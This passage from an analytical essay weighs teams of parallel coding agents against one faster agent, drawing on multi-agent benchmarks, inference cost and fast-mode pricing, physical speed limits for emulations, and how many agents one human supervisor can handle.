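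The compiler relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and its output runs more slowly than GCC's even with GCC's optimisations off. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini could not fix all the remaining problems by running the agents for longer.

### What one fast agent would have done with the compiler

Carlini had no single agent to compare with his team of 16, but his totals allow a rough estimate. The team wrote 140 million tokens in two weeks, or about 116 tokens a second. A single agent writing at that rate without pausing would have produced as much text in the same time, and one of the models that Wiedmann and colleagues timed was slightly faster.

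No agent writes without pausing, however. If all 16 ran for the full two weeks, each averaged about seven tokens a second. At an assumed writing speed of 70 tokens a second, each agent was writing for a tenth of the time. They presumably spent the rest reading code, compiling it and running tests. Carlini found that the agents would spend hours on tests if he let them, so he gave them a quick option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests.

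On these figures, a single agent that did everything in turn would need 32 weeks, and writing instantly would save only about three of them. Faster hardware would also shorten the reading, but not the tests. The 16 agents gained a lot by waiting for 16 test runs at once. A fast agent could do the same by starting several test runs and working on another bug while they ran. This would have worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. On the kernel, before Carlini divided the debugging, there was only one bug to work on at a time, so neither more agents nor more test runs could help, though a faster agent would have thought about each bug more quickly.

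### Good and bad ways to divide a program

Carlini's example is a single case, but *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) compares several ways of dividing the same program among agents. One gives each file to a different agent. Another, called Co-Coder, groups files that depend heavily on one another and gives each group to one agent, which can start as soon as the files it needs are ready. The table shows averages for two programs, with speedups relative to sequential work.

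| Program and method | Hidden or supplied tests passed | Speedup | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| cookiecutter, sequential | 59 of 375 | 1.0 | $1.80 |
| cookiecutter, divided by file | 47 | 2.0 | $2.37 |
| cookiecutter, Claude Code's agent teams | 16 | 12.6 | $0.21 |
| cookiecutter, Co-Coder | 75 | 2.5 | $0.87 |
| bplustree, sequential | 18 of 356 | 1.0 | $0.99 |
| bplustree, divided by file | 22 | 0.9 | $1.30 |
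| bplustree, Claude Code's agent teams | 56 | 2.1 | $0.67 |
| bplustree, Co-Coder | 73 | 1.7 | $0.56 |

Dividing bplustree by file slowed the work slightly, while grouping related files made the work 1.7 times as fast. Claude Code's teams were far faster on cookiecutter, but they passed only 16 tests, so the speedup was not a success. Even the best method left most tests failing, and the results for bplustree varied widely between runs. But Co-Coder cost about half as much as sequential work on both programs. To compete with Co-Coder on cookiecutter, a single agent would have to work 2.5 times as fast at half the cost and produce better results.

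Work gets harder to divide well as a team grows. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compares teams of two, four and eight agents on one program. With eight, the manager gave several agents different functions in the same file, and they made competing changes. In a scripted test in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), n agents that rewrote one file at the same time caused n−1 conflicts. Warning them didn't help, because the warnings arrived after the edits. Planning the edits beforehand prevented all conflicts with up to 32 agents. But if the plan prevents conflicts by making the agents take turns, they finish no sooner than one agent would.

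### More checking or more agents

Some of a team's gain comes from spending more rather than from dividing the work. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents build whole programs, either alone or with permission to start up to 20 subagents. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only one to five percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. A single agent did at least as well for the same money.

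The gain was larger on hard tasks, partly because single agents stopped too early. In one hard task, agents had to rebuild a database tool and could run the original for comparison. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped when its program passed 47% of the hidden tests, while a team reached 77%. When Lyu and colleagues told the single agent to examine the original's behaviour first, it reached 75%. A faster agent could do this extra checking without finishing later, as long as the checks run quickly.

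A single agent can also make less progress in a long conversation because it keeps making small changes to the same code. In runs lasting many hours, single agents made faster early progress when they periodically restarted with an empty conversation. Carlini's agents did this in every session, though each then had to spend time finding out what the others had done. An operator who replaces a team with one fast agent may therefore need to restart it regularly, with less time between restarts the faster it runs.

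Newer models gain less from subagents. On the database tool, a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent passed 88% of the hidden tests, and subagents added only two percentage points.

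## Groups of up to 128 agents

Carlini's team of 16 agents was large for these experiments, most of which used five or fewer. Larger groups show whether coordination inevitably cancels out what each new member adds, which would favour a few fast agents, or whether a better way of sharing information can prevent that.

### Tokens per agent

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) ran teams of one to 32 agents on eight web applications, including a shop, a library system and a birthday reminder. The model and the roles, such as architect and engineer, stayed the same. As teams grew, the average number of tokens per agent fell, reached its lowest point near eight agents for seven applications and at six for the other, and then rose. The total number of tokens rose throughout.

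Average token use per agent is a poor guide to the best size for a team that does one job together. If one agent writes an application with 10,000 tokens and eight agents need 40,000 for the same application, the average is half as high but the total is four times as high. An extra agent lowers the average whenever it adds fewer tokens than the current average, even if it contributes nothing useful.

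A simple formula produces the same curve. Let an application need F tokens whatever the size of the team, let each of the n agents add a tokens, and let coordination add bn². The average per agent is then

F/n + a + bn,

which is lowest when n = √(F/b). With F = 6,400 and b = 100, the lowest average comes at eight agents, where each agent's share of the fixed cost and its share of the coordination cost are both 800 tokens. The total is still lowest with one agent.

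Wu, Liang and Hu acknowledge that their measure leaves out quality and completion time, and they didn't report either for different team sizes. Readers therefore can't tell from these figures whether eight agents wrote better applications than one or finished sooner.

They also designed a layout based on Brooks's surgical team. A coordinator divides the job among specialists and combines their results, and specialists contact one another directly only when their parts depend on each other. They compared this layout on five applications with MetaGPT, an older system that gives agents the roles of a software company, and separately with Claude Code.

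| Surgical team compared with | Required functions completed | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 84% against 51% | 7,637 against 1,896 | 136 against 24 seconds |
| Claude Code | 86% against 82% | 7,437 against 7,280 | 215 against 160 seconds |

The surgical team used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT, which may explain much of its better result. It completed about as much as Claude Code with about as many tokens, but took 34% longer. One inventory application caused most of that delay, and on the other four the surgical team was only 6% slower. The token counts for the inventory application are implausibly low, at 1,174 for roughly a thousand lines of code. Since the comparison didn't vary the size of the team, it can't show whether a coordinator lets more agents work together efficiently.

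### Data split among a hundred agents

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, tested whether a large group gets the right answer, which token counts don't show. They split the data for each of 30 problems equally among 2 to 100 agents, so that no agent could solve a problem alone. They used three open models and three ways of communicating: messages to a chosen agent, broadcasts to everyone, and shared files.

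The problems come in three kinds. In aggregation problems, such as finding the largest number, each agent can work on its own share and one agent can combine the results. In neighbour problems, such as a running total, each agent mainly needs data from the agents next to it. In shuffle problems, such as sorting a list, any agent may need data from any other. The table gives the percentage of agents that submitted the correct answer when running on DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models.

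| Agents | Aggregation | Neighbour | Shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.0 | 61.7 | 36.2 |
| 5 | 72.0 | 55.3 | 17.2 |
| 10 | 68.7 | 28.3 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 65.7 | 29.5 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 38.1 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 14.3 | 0.0 |

The other two models did much worse, averaging 16.9% and 8.2% over all sizes, compared with 36.9% for DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues ran each combination of problem, model, group size and way of communicating only once, so small differences, such as the one between 50 and 100 agents on aggregation, mean little. The overall decline is more credible because it appears with all three models.

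Some of the decline comes from the growing amount of data rather than from coordination. Each agent's share of the data stayed the same size, so a hundred agents had 50 times as much data as two. A single agent that received all the data at once also did worse as the amount grew. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, its success on aggregation fell from 96.7% with two agents' data to 20% with a hundred agents' data.

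The lone agent still beat the team on every kind of problem and at every team size. The size of its lead is uncertain because Liu and colleagues report two results for teams of GPT-OSS-120B. Pairs averaged about 62% in the comparison with the lone agent but 34% in the main results. An average share of the data was about 312 tokens, so a hundred shares would usually fit into one model's context window of 128,000 tokens. A firm with problems of this size would do better to give everything to one agent, and a faster agent would finish sooner.

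### Where the groups failed

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause of each failure in about 300 runs. In 37% of the runs, at least one agent submitted its answer before it had received data from enough other agents. One agent in a group of 100 stopped after receiving data from 28 others and answered 208 instead of 114. In 30%, the agents disagreed. Another group of 100 gave 12 different answers to one problem, although 86 agents gave the same answer. In 29%, an agent had all the data but calculated wrongly. Some runs had more than one of these faults.

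The agents could only exchange information and submit an answer, so they had to do all arithmetic without running code. Agents with ordinary programming tools would avoid many of the calculation errors, though not the early submissions.

The reported message density implies that a DeepSeek agent delivered about three messages in a pair and between 12 and 14 in groups of 20, 50 or 100. From 20 to 100 agents, total messages therefore grew roughly in proportion to group size, while the number of possible pairs rose from 190 to 4,950. So the groups didn't fail because messages multiplied with the number of pairs. On shuffle problems, the agents needed far more information from one another than they exchanged.

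An informal leader didn't solve this. On some aggregation problems, nearly all messages went to one agent, which combined them successfully. On shuffle problems, however, no run succeeded when one agent received much more than its share of messages, while a third of the other runs did. Liu and colleagues think the leader became overwhelmed. But leaders may have emerged mostly in large groups, which failed at these problems anyway. A round of planning before the agents exchanged data raised DeepSeek's success rate on shuffle problems from 11.5% to 17.8%.

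### How much each agent has to read

Even a manageable number of messages takes each agent time and tokens to read. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested a design in which agents work one after another and each reads the summaries of everyone before it. The last of n agents reads n−1 summaries, and together they read n(n−1)/2, which is also the number of possible pairs of agents. Five agents read ten summaries and seven read 21, not counting any work sent back to an earlier agent.

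With GPT-5-mini on command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded 29.6% of the time, three agents 34.1%, five 34.8% and seven 31.5%. Sander and colleagues attribute much of the drop from five agents to seven to the time limit, which the single agent exceeded about three times in a run and the seven agents exceeded 50 times. Because the seven agents worked in turn, a faster model might have prevented some of the drop.

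An agent that discards old messages has less to read, but it may lose something it needs. In *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026), an agent arranged up to 20 meetings at once. With the full history, it did almost as well as with perfect recall but used a growing number of tokens. With a limited memory that dropped the oldest messages, 97% of its proposals at 20 meetings repeated times someone had already rejected.

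### A searchable store instead of managers

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ScaleMAS, a system from Meta and Harvard. Agents publish their results in a shared store, and each agent decides which of the others' results to read. The system has no orchestrator, no assigned roles and no messages between agents.

A published message contains the piece of work, its result, a short explanation and references to the earlier messages it builds on. The system rejects a message if it refers to one that doesn't exist or if the explanation leaves out what a reference contributed. Nobody can edit or delete a message. An agent reads messages by searching the store in its own words or by opening messages whose numbers it already knows. Each search returns at most eight.

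The main part of a message is limited to 256 tokens in some tasks and 1,024 in others. With the 256-token limit, eight messages come to at most about 2,000 tokens, plus explanations and references, whether the group has eight agents or 128. An agent that had to read a message of that length from each of 127 other agents would have to read over 32,000 tokens.

With only eight places, the order of the results matters. The system adds a score between 0 and 1 for how well a message matches the search to a weight for how often others have cited it. The weight s starts at 0, and each citation changes it to

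s + 0.3 × (1 − s).

One citation gives a message a weight of 0.3, and a second soon afterwards raises it to 0.51. All weights shrink by 2% at every step, so a message that is no longer cited loses half its weight in about 34 steps. A message that matches a search only 60% as well as the best match, but has two recent citations, scores 1.11 and ranks above an uncited best match, which scores 1.

One test was to find contradictions that the researchers had planted in software manuals. In one manual, some files shrank from 960 to 400 megabytes according to one passage, but to 720 according to an altered one. One agent published the 400-megabyte figure at step 2. At step 218 another agent read the altered passage, searched the store for its wording, found the earlier message and reported the contradiction. Neither agent had to identify the other in advance, whereas a manager would have had to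 remember both passages or know which agents to bring together.

### What larger groups achieved

Qi and colleagues tested ScaleMAS mostly with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and repeated some of the tests with the stronger Claude 5 Sonnet. The proofs were in algebra and were written so that a computer could check them.

| Task | Model | One agent | Larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | Qwen3.5-9B | 38.1% | 65.3% (16 agents) |
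| Proofs | Qwen3.5-9B | 24.0% | 56.0% (16 agents) |
| Contradictions, 160 passages | Qwen3.5-9B | 4.1% | 29.4% (16 agents) |
| Contradictions, 320 passages | Claude 5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 57.5% (8 agents) |

On software repair, success levelled off after eight agents. Independent agents levelled off there too, so the model's ability was probably the limit. Success on proofs reached just under 60% with 128 agents, hardly more than with 16. But groups found more contradictions each time they doubled in size, reaching 50.9% with 128 agents. Increasing the number of agents eightfold, from 16 to 128, multiplied the contradictions found by 1.7. Two systems that deliver everyone's work to every agent never found more than 7%.

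The scoring favours large groups. For web research, proofs and software repair, a group succeeded if any one of its agents was right. A computer can pick out a correct proof, but a firm with 16 different answers to a research question doesn't know which to use. In the search for contradictions, false reports weren't penalised, so a group that reported every passage would have scored 100%.

Comparing three groups of four agents, one with a shared store, one with private stores and one with no store, removes most of this advantage, because each group has four chances to be right.

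| Four agents with | Web research | Proofs | Software repair | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared store | 55.1% | 42.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% |
| A private store each | 46.8% | 38.0% | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| No store | 38.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% | 8.1% |

On web research, the shared store adds 17 percentage points over independent agents. About half of that comes from reading other agents' messages and the other half from keeping searchable notes, which a single agent can also do.

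### Could one fast agent match the group?

With Qwen3.5-9B on web research, a lone agent took 304 turns on average, and each agent in a group of eight took 205. If all turns take equally long, the group finishes about 1.5 times as fast, or somewhat less because it has to wait for its slowest member. The eight agents together took 5.4 times as many turns as the lone agent. A single agent would have to run eight times as fast to take that many turns in the same time as the group.

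Qi and colleagues didn't test a single agent with that many turns. In web research, each agent could take at most 300 actions, such as opening a document, and the lone agent's average of 304 turns suggests it usually reached the limit. In the harder search for contradictions, the limit was 250 actions for 320 passages, so a lone agent couldn't have opened them all one by one. Eight agents could take 2,000 actions in total. Much of their advantage could therefore come from reading more of the manual, and a fast agent with good notes could do that alone.

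A group can lose a member and carry on, an advantage that speed can't provide. When Qi and colleagues made each agent miss four steps out of five at random, eight agents still solved 22% of the proofs, while a lone agent solved only 2%. A system that sent every result through a single coordinator lost more than half of its score when agents missed only one step in five. A firm that relies on one fast agent could reduce the risk by storing that agent's notes so that a replacement can continue from them.

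### A law of numbers or a result of design

In ScaleMAS, coordination overhead depends on how agents find information as well as on how many agents there are. Without the citation weight, eight agents answered 40.8% of the web research questions instead of 60.0%, hardly more than a single agent, and they read no fewer tokens. Searches that ignored citations did no better than choosing at random among the matching messages.

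The eight agents' 5.4-fold increase in turns also contrasts with Kim and colleagues' estimate that turns rise faster than the number of agents. But a shared store isn't enough by itself. In SILO-BENCH, DeepSeek did worse with shared files (31.5%) than with broadcasts (40.4%). Those files had no content search or ranking, though the tasks and models also differed.

Communication can even make each agent more productive. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents play ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The teams had a shared log but no orchestrator. Five communicating agents completed 8.0% of the games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. It took 33 independent agents to match the team of five. The gain came from only a few games. In one of them, teams of five succeeded 65% of the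 time, while all 64 attempts by single agents failed.

A fast agent that made those 64 attempts one after another, forgetting each one, would presumably have failed too. It would have to carry its discoveries from one attempt to the next, as the team did through its log. Park and colleagues also found conditions in which communication didn't help. When tokens were limited, independent agents did better than communicating ones. On command-line tasks, where agents couldn't reliably tell which of two partial solutions was better, two communicating agents did no better than two separate attempts.

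Some coordination comes from the work itself, and no design can remove it. To sort a list split among a hundred agents, one agent can collect the other 99 shares, which takes 99 transfers. SILO-BENCH required every agent to submit the whole sorted list, which takes 9,900 transfers if each agent collects the data separately. A firm normally needs only one copy of the answer, so only 99 of those transfers are due to splitting the data, and the rest are due to the benchmark's rules.

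By contrast, the number of possible contradictions between passages is the same whether one agent reads the manual or 128 do. The 320 passages form 51,040 pairs, any of which might conflict. A faster agent working alone gets through the passages sooner, but to notice a conflict it must still remember, or find in its notes, something it read hundreds of steps earlier. Part of the coordination work is therefore unavoidable, because the task sets a minimum amount of information that someone has to combine. How far a group exceeds that minimum depends mostly on its design.

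### Copied memories and shared context

The evidence on shared memory comes from language models, so it applies to emulations and other digital minds only by analogy. Copies such as those of Hanson's software developer start with the same memories, and a store like that of ScaleMAS would help them share what they learn afterwards. Emulations could also save a paused copy of each worker when it finishes a task. Instead of relying on a note of a few hundred words, a colleague could then wake the copy and ask it questions, though it would not know what had happened since it was paused.

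An agent with direct access to the memories of 127 colleagues would still have to search them for the few that matter. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares private memories, one memory for the whole team, and a mixture in which agents keep their own experiences but share the methods they derive from them. A fully shared memory makes it easier to reuse what others have learned, but it may return more irrelevant material as more agents write to it. With a memory that made experience easier to reuse, small teams could outperform larger ones over a long series of tasks.

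Sharing memory also creates problems that separate memories avoid. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) warns that without coordination, agents overwrite one another's entries or rely on outdated ones. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) adds that someone must decide how to handle contradictory entries and who may see which memories. ScaleMAS avoids overwriting because messages can't be changed, but mistakes can still spread. On one research question, every agent in groups of two and four gave the same wrong name. In a group of eight, some agents found the right name, and the others switched to it after one search each.

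Identical agents that shared everything would have little reason to stay separate, except to work at the same time. Wu, Luo and colleagues cite a 2026 argument by Xu and others that when all agents in a team are the same model, one agent can often do their parts in turn and save computing by reusing text it has already processed. If it ran fast enough, it could also finish as soon as the team. But better memory sharing also makes a large group easier to coordinate, so a firm gains less by replacing the group with one fast agent.

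## What it costs to run a model faster

A firm that replaces a group of agents with one fast agent pays more for each token. In late 2026 Anthropic charged twice its normal price to run a model at up to 2.5 times the normal speed. In February it had charged six times the normal price for the same speedup.

### Why slow tokens are cheap

To write a token, a chip has to read all of the model's parameters, the numbers that define the model, from its memory. A model with 8 billion parameters normally takes up 16 gigabytes. An H100 reads about 3,300 gigabytes a second, so this takes nearly 5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.02. The chip can therefore read the parameters once and write the next token of many different conversations, which together form a batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the time per token in this simplest case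 as the longer of

reading time and batch size × arithmetic time.

On an H100, reading the model's weights from memory takes as long as the arithmetic when the batch is about 300 conversations. Up to that size, adding a conversation costs the operator almost nothing and doesn't slow the others down. If the chip served one conversation instead of 300, each token would cost 300 times as much.

In this simple case, a smaller batch raises the cost without making anything faster, because the chip has to read all the parameters anyway. In real systems, smaller batches do increase speed, because the chip has fewer stored conversation contexts to read, and these can be long. Chips that share a model also have less data to exchange. mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference* explains the faster services that AI companies sell as the same model run with a different batch size and higher priority on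 the chips.

### Why more chips stop helping

An operator can shorten the reading time by dividing the parameters among several chips. Two chips take half as long to read them, so the cost per token hardly changes. But the chips must then combine their partial results, which in Erdil's model happens four times in each of the model's layers. Each exchange takes longer when more chips take part. With L layers and N chips, the time per token is

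4L × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + R/N,

where R is the time one chip would need to read everything. The table applies this to Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, for which R is about 42 milliseconds.

| Chips | Reading (milliseconds) | Exchanging (milliseconds) | Tokens per second | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 47 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 89 | 1.05 |
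| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 154 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 219 | 1.7 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 194 | 7.7 |

Going from two chips to eight makes the model 3.3 times as fast and raises the cost per token by only a fifth. Going from eight to 26 makes it another 52% faster but more than doubles the cost. Beyond 26, extra chips slow the model down. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of this work by the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that without the delays extra chips cause, operators could quadruple the speed each time they doubled the cost per token.

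Real prices vary more than the table shows, because the formula assumes short prompts and unlimited capacity to send data between chips. Under those assumptions, the highest speed costs only about three times the minimum per token, which Erdil considers unrealistic. When this capacity is limited, operators have to shrink the batch as well as add chips to raise speed.

Larger models have lower top speeds. Erdil estimates from reports of GPT-4's design that its top speed is 56 tokens a second, on 173 chips. As a rule of thumb, a model with four times as many parameters runs half as fast. Memory eight times as fast only doubles the speed. Speculative decoding, in which the model checks several drafted tokens at once, can double the speed of a large model at no extra cost, according to Epoch AI.

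Other hardware can run models much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, or 14 times its standard speed. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer and puts memory beside the processors on it, which reduces both the time spent reading from memory and the number of slow exchanges between chips.

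### Prices in 2026

Anthropic's fast mode cost six times the standard price when it was introduced. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* lists $30 per million tokens read and $150 per million written for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $5 and $25 at standard speed. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* reports that Anthropic cut the fast mode price to a third of its previous level in May. By November, Anthropic's *Fast mode* listed $16 and $80 for the newer Claude Fable 5.2, and TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* gives that model's standard price as $8 and $40.

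| Offer | Speed compared with standard | Price per token compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Up to 2.5 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Up to 2.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 1.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Ultrafast | Up to 14 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 until the end of February 2027, then 6 |

The Codex rates come from OpenAI's *Speed* and the Ultrafast rates from OpenAI's *Flagship models*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists half the standard rate for work the customer doesn't need at once and twice the standard rate for Fast mode, so the same token can cost four times as much in Fast mode as in the slower service.

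These prices may differ a good deal from what the service costs to run. Anthropic's price fell by two-thirds in about four months while the advertised speedup stayed the same, so the original price probably reflected scarce capacity or a high margin as well as the cost of the chips.

The advertised speeds are also maximums. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed for GPT-5.6 Sol but only guarantees enterprise customers more than 80 tokens a second. If 750 tokens a second is 14 times the standard speed, the standard speed is about 54 tokens a second, and the guaranteed speed is about 1.5 times that.

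### Three agents or one fast one

By Amdahl's formula, three perfectly coordinated agents finish a job with p = 0.9 in 0.4 of the time one agent needs. That makes them 2.5 times as fast, the same as one agent in fast mode, without writing more tokens than one agent would. Real teams write more, and those that Kim and colleagues tested took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent. The table uses these ratios as multiples of the token bill, except for the centralised team, whose reported successes per token imply a bill about three times that of a single agent.

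| Way to work 2.5 times as fast | Token bill |
|---|---|
| Three agents, perfect coordination | 1 |
| Independent team | 1.6 |
| Fast mode, November 2026 | 2 |
| Centralised team | About 3 |
| Fast mode, February 2026 | 6 |
| Hybrid team | 6.2 |

The table is biased toward the teams because it assumes that coordination uses tokens but takes no time. Even so, the price cut moved fast mode from nearly the most expensive option to one of the cheapest. The independent team still costs less, but it succeeded less often than a single agent.

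Fast mode becomes cheaper than a team if the team wastes enough tokens. Let E be the share of tokens in the parallelisable part that go to useful work. The team's bill is then 0.1 + 0.9/E, which reaches fast mode's bill of 2 when E is 0.47. At that point the firm needs seven agents rather than three to work 2.5 times as fast. At February's price for fast mode, a team was cheaper as long as E was above 0.15.

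When p is 0.5, adding agents can never make the work more than twice as fast, so only a faster agent can reach a speedup of 2.5 times. A fast mode that runs 2.5 times as fast gives that full speedup only on a job with no waiting. If waiting takes more than a sixth of the job's time at normal speed, the speedup falls below two times.

### How waiting changes the choice

Fast mode makes the model write faster but doesn't speed up its tools. Several agents can wait for their tools at the same time, so a team keeps its advantage as long as the waiting is spread evenly over the job and the tools can serve all the agents at once.

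| Share of time spent waiting | One agent, 2.5 times as fast | One agent, 14 times as fast | Three agents, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 14 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

In the programming sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, tools took about 60% of the time between a request and its answer, so fast mode would have delivered answers only 1.3 times as fast. The model's work took up about 14% of a whole session, including time spent waiting for users, with each wait capped at an hour. Fast mode would therefore have shortened the session by less than 9%.

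Waiting makes each hour saved more expensive, because fast mode doesn't shorten it. Suppose a ten-hour job uses $100 of tokens at standard speed, and fast mode doubles the bill. If the job involves no waiting, fast mode finishes it in four hours, and the firm pays about $17 for each hour it saves. If six of the ten hours are waiting, the job still takes 7.6 hours, and each hour saved costs about $42. That may be worthwhile when an engineer needs the result to continue working, but less so when the job runs overnight. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and standard speed for long autonomous tasks.

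Fast mode doesn't shorten all of the model's own time either. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for developers says that it mainly makes the model write faster, not start sooner. If a step takes two seconds to start and then produces 200 tokens at 50 a second, it takes six seconds at standard speed and 3.6 in fast mode, a gain of 1.7 times. An agent that takes many short steps therefore gains less than one that writes long answers.

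OpenAI reports a larger benefit from Ultrafast. Its researchers used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, and now they can sometimes go through several rounds in a working day. For most research, this would require very quick experiments. Fitting three 12-hour overnight runs into a nine-hour working day would mean completing each run four times as fast. If the model writes 14 times as fast, this is possible only if experiments and other tools account for no more than 19% of the original 12 hours.

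### A fast agent for the sequential part

A firm can combine speed and headcount by giving the part of a job that can't be divided to a fast agent and the rest to ordinary ones. With p = 0.9 and ten ordinary agents, the job takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 units of time. If an agent 2.5 times as fast does the sequential tenth, the job takes 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 units.

| Ten agents, p = 0.9, no waiting | Speedup | Token bill |
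|---|---|---|
| All at standard speed | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Fast agent for the sequential part | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| All in fast mode | 13.2 | 2.0 |

The first 46% increase in speed raises the bill by only 10%. An orchestrator often does much of the sequential work. It should run in fast mode from the start, because switching mid-conversation means paying the full fast-mode price for all the context the model has to reread. Rereading half a million tokens costs $8 on Fable 5.2.

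### Hanson's assumption at today's prices

Language models don't fit Hanson's assumption that the cost of running a mind for an hour rises in proportion to its speed. In fast mode, Fable 5.2 writes up to 2.5 times as many tokens an hour and each token costs twice as much, so an hour at full speed costs five times as much instead of 2.5 times. This matches an hourly cost that rises with speed to the power of about 1.8. For Ultrafast at its later price, the exponent is about 1.7, assuming it also makes the newer models 14 times faster.

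An exponent as high as 1.7 would settle the dispute between Hanson and his critics in Hanson's favour. The small firm of 21 members at 16 times the speed would then cost 4.7 times as much as the firm with one fast boss and 320 ordinary employees. When speed is this expensive, a firm should buy it only for the few members whose work holds up everyone else.

Speeding up an emulation may raise the cost of each thought less, however, because emulations lack the savings from batching that a language model loses when it runs faster. A chip can serve 300 conversations from one set of parameters because all 300 use the same model. Two emulations have different brains, and even copies of one person begin to differ as they learn. Each emulation therefore needs a lot of memory and processing to itself, whatever its speed. Doubling its speed means dividing its brain among twice as many chips, and the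 cost of a thought stays roughly constant until the chips spend much of their time exchanging signals, as in the first rows of the Llama table.

### Physical limits for emulations

The first limit on speed would probably be the time chips need to exchange signals. A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, so suppose that an emulation has to update every part of the brain once per millisecond of its own time, and that neighbouring chips exchange signals after each update. At k times human speed, each update and exchange must fit into 1/k milliseconds. Erdil assumes that a signal takes about one microsecond to travel between chips, which would use up all the available time at 1,000 times human speed, the speed of Hanson's typical worker. Epoch AI gives 30 microseconds as the minimum for one common way of combining results across eight H100s, which would limit an emulation to about 33 times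 human speed.

Better connections could raise this limit, but no signal can travel faster than light. If workers run at 1,000 times human speed, a boss 21 times as fast as the workers has 48 billionths of a second for each update. Light covers about 14 metres in that time, so neighbouring parts of the boss's brain must be closer together than that. Distant parts can be further apart, since signals between them also take longer in a real brain. In a brain running at a million times human speed, light covers only 30 centimetres per update.

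Heat then becomes a problem, because a faster emulation uses more power but has less space for its hardware. A human brain uses about 20 watts. An emulation that used no more energy per thought than a brain would need 420 kilowatts to run at 21,000 times human speed, and engineers could remove that much heat from a room 14 metres across. At a million times human speed it would need 20 megawatts, and if most of its hardware had to fit within 30 centimetres, no existing cooling system could keep it from overheating. Raising the clock speed of each chip instead of adding chips doesn't avoid this, since chips usually need a higher voltage to run faster, which increases the energy used per operation.

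## One person supervising many fast agents

A firm can pay to speed up its agents, but that doesn't make their human supervisors read any faster. Research on how many machines one person can handle began before coding agents existed, with studies of robot and drone operators.

### Neglect time and fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich start with a simple robot that has to cross a field of trees and rocks. Its user sets a direction, and the robot drives until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. Neglect time is how long a machine works well enough without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again.

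Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can keep usefully at work. While one machine runs unattended, the operator can attend to others, and the number of others is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Counting the first machine as well, fan-out is

neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose a coding agent works for 10 minutes and then needs two minutes of a developer's time. The developer can attend to five other agents during those 10 minutes, so the fan-out, or number of agents one developer can supervise, is 10/2 + 1 = 6.

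Both times depend on the operator as well as the machine. An operator who distrusts a robot steps in sooner, and one who sees it heading into a dead end steps in before it stops. Interaction is mostly thinking, which is hard to time, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, calculate the interaction effort from fan-out and from how long each robot stays active.

Each interaction also takes longer when there are more machines, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. If every additional agent added 12 seconds to each interaction, fan-out in the example would fall from six to between four and five. The task can reduce the useful number of machines further. A task with two targets needs only two robots, and robots that start in the same corner get in one another's way, much like agents that edit the same file.

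### What speed does to fan-out

If the agents run five times as fast, they finish the same work in two minutes instead of ten, but the developer still needs two minutes to read the result. Fan-out falls to 2/2 + 1 = 2. As with Garicano's experts, the number of workers one supervisor can handle depends on the supervisor's speed relative to theirs. Olsen and Goodrich noticed that slowing a robot down has the reverse effect and lengthens its neglect time, though this is a poor solution if the robot is supposed to reach its target quickly.

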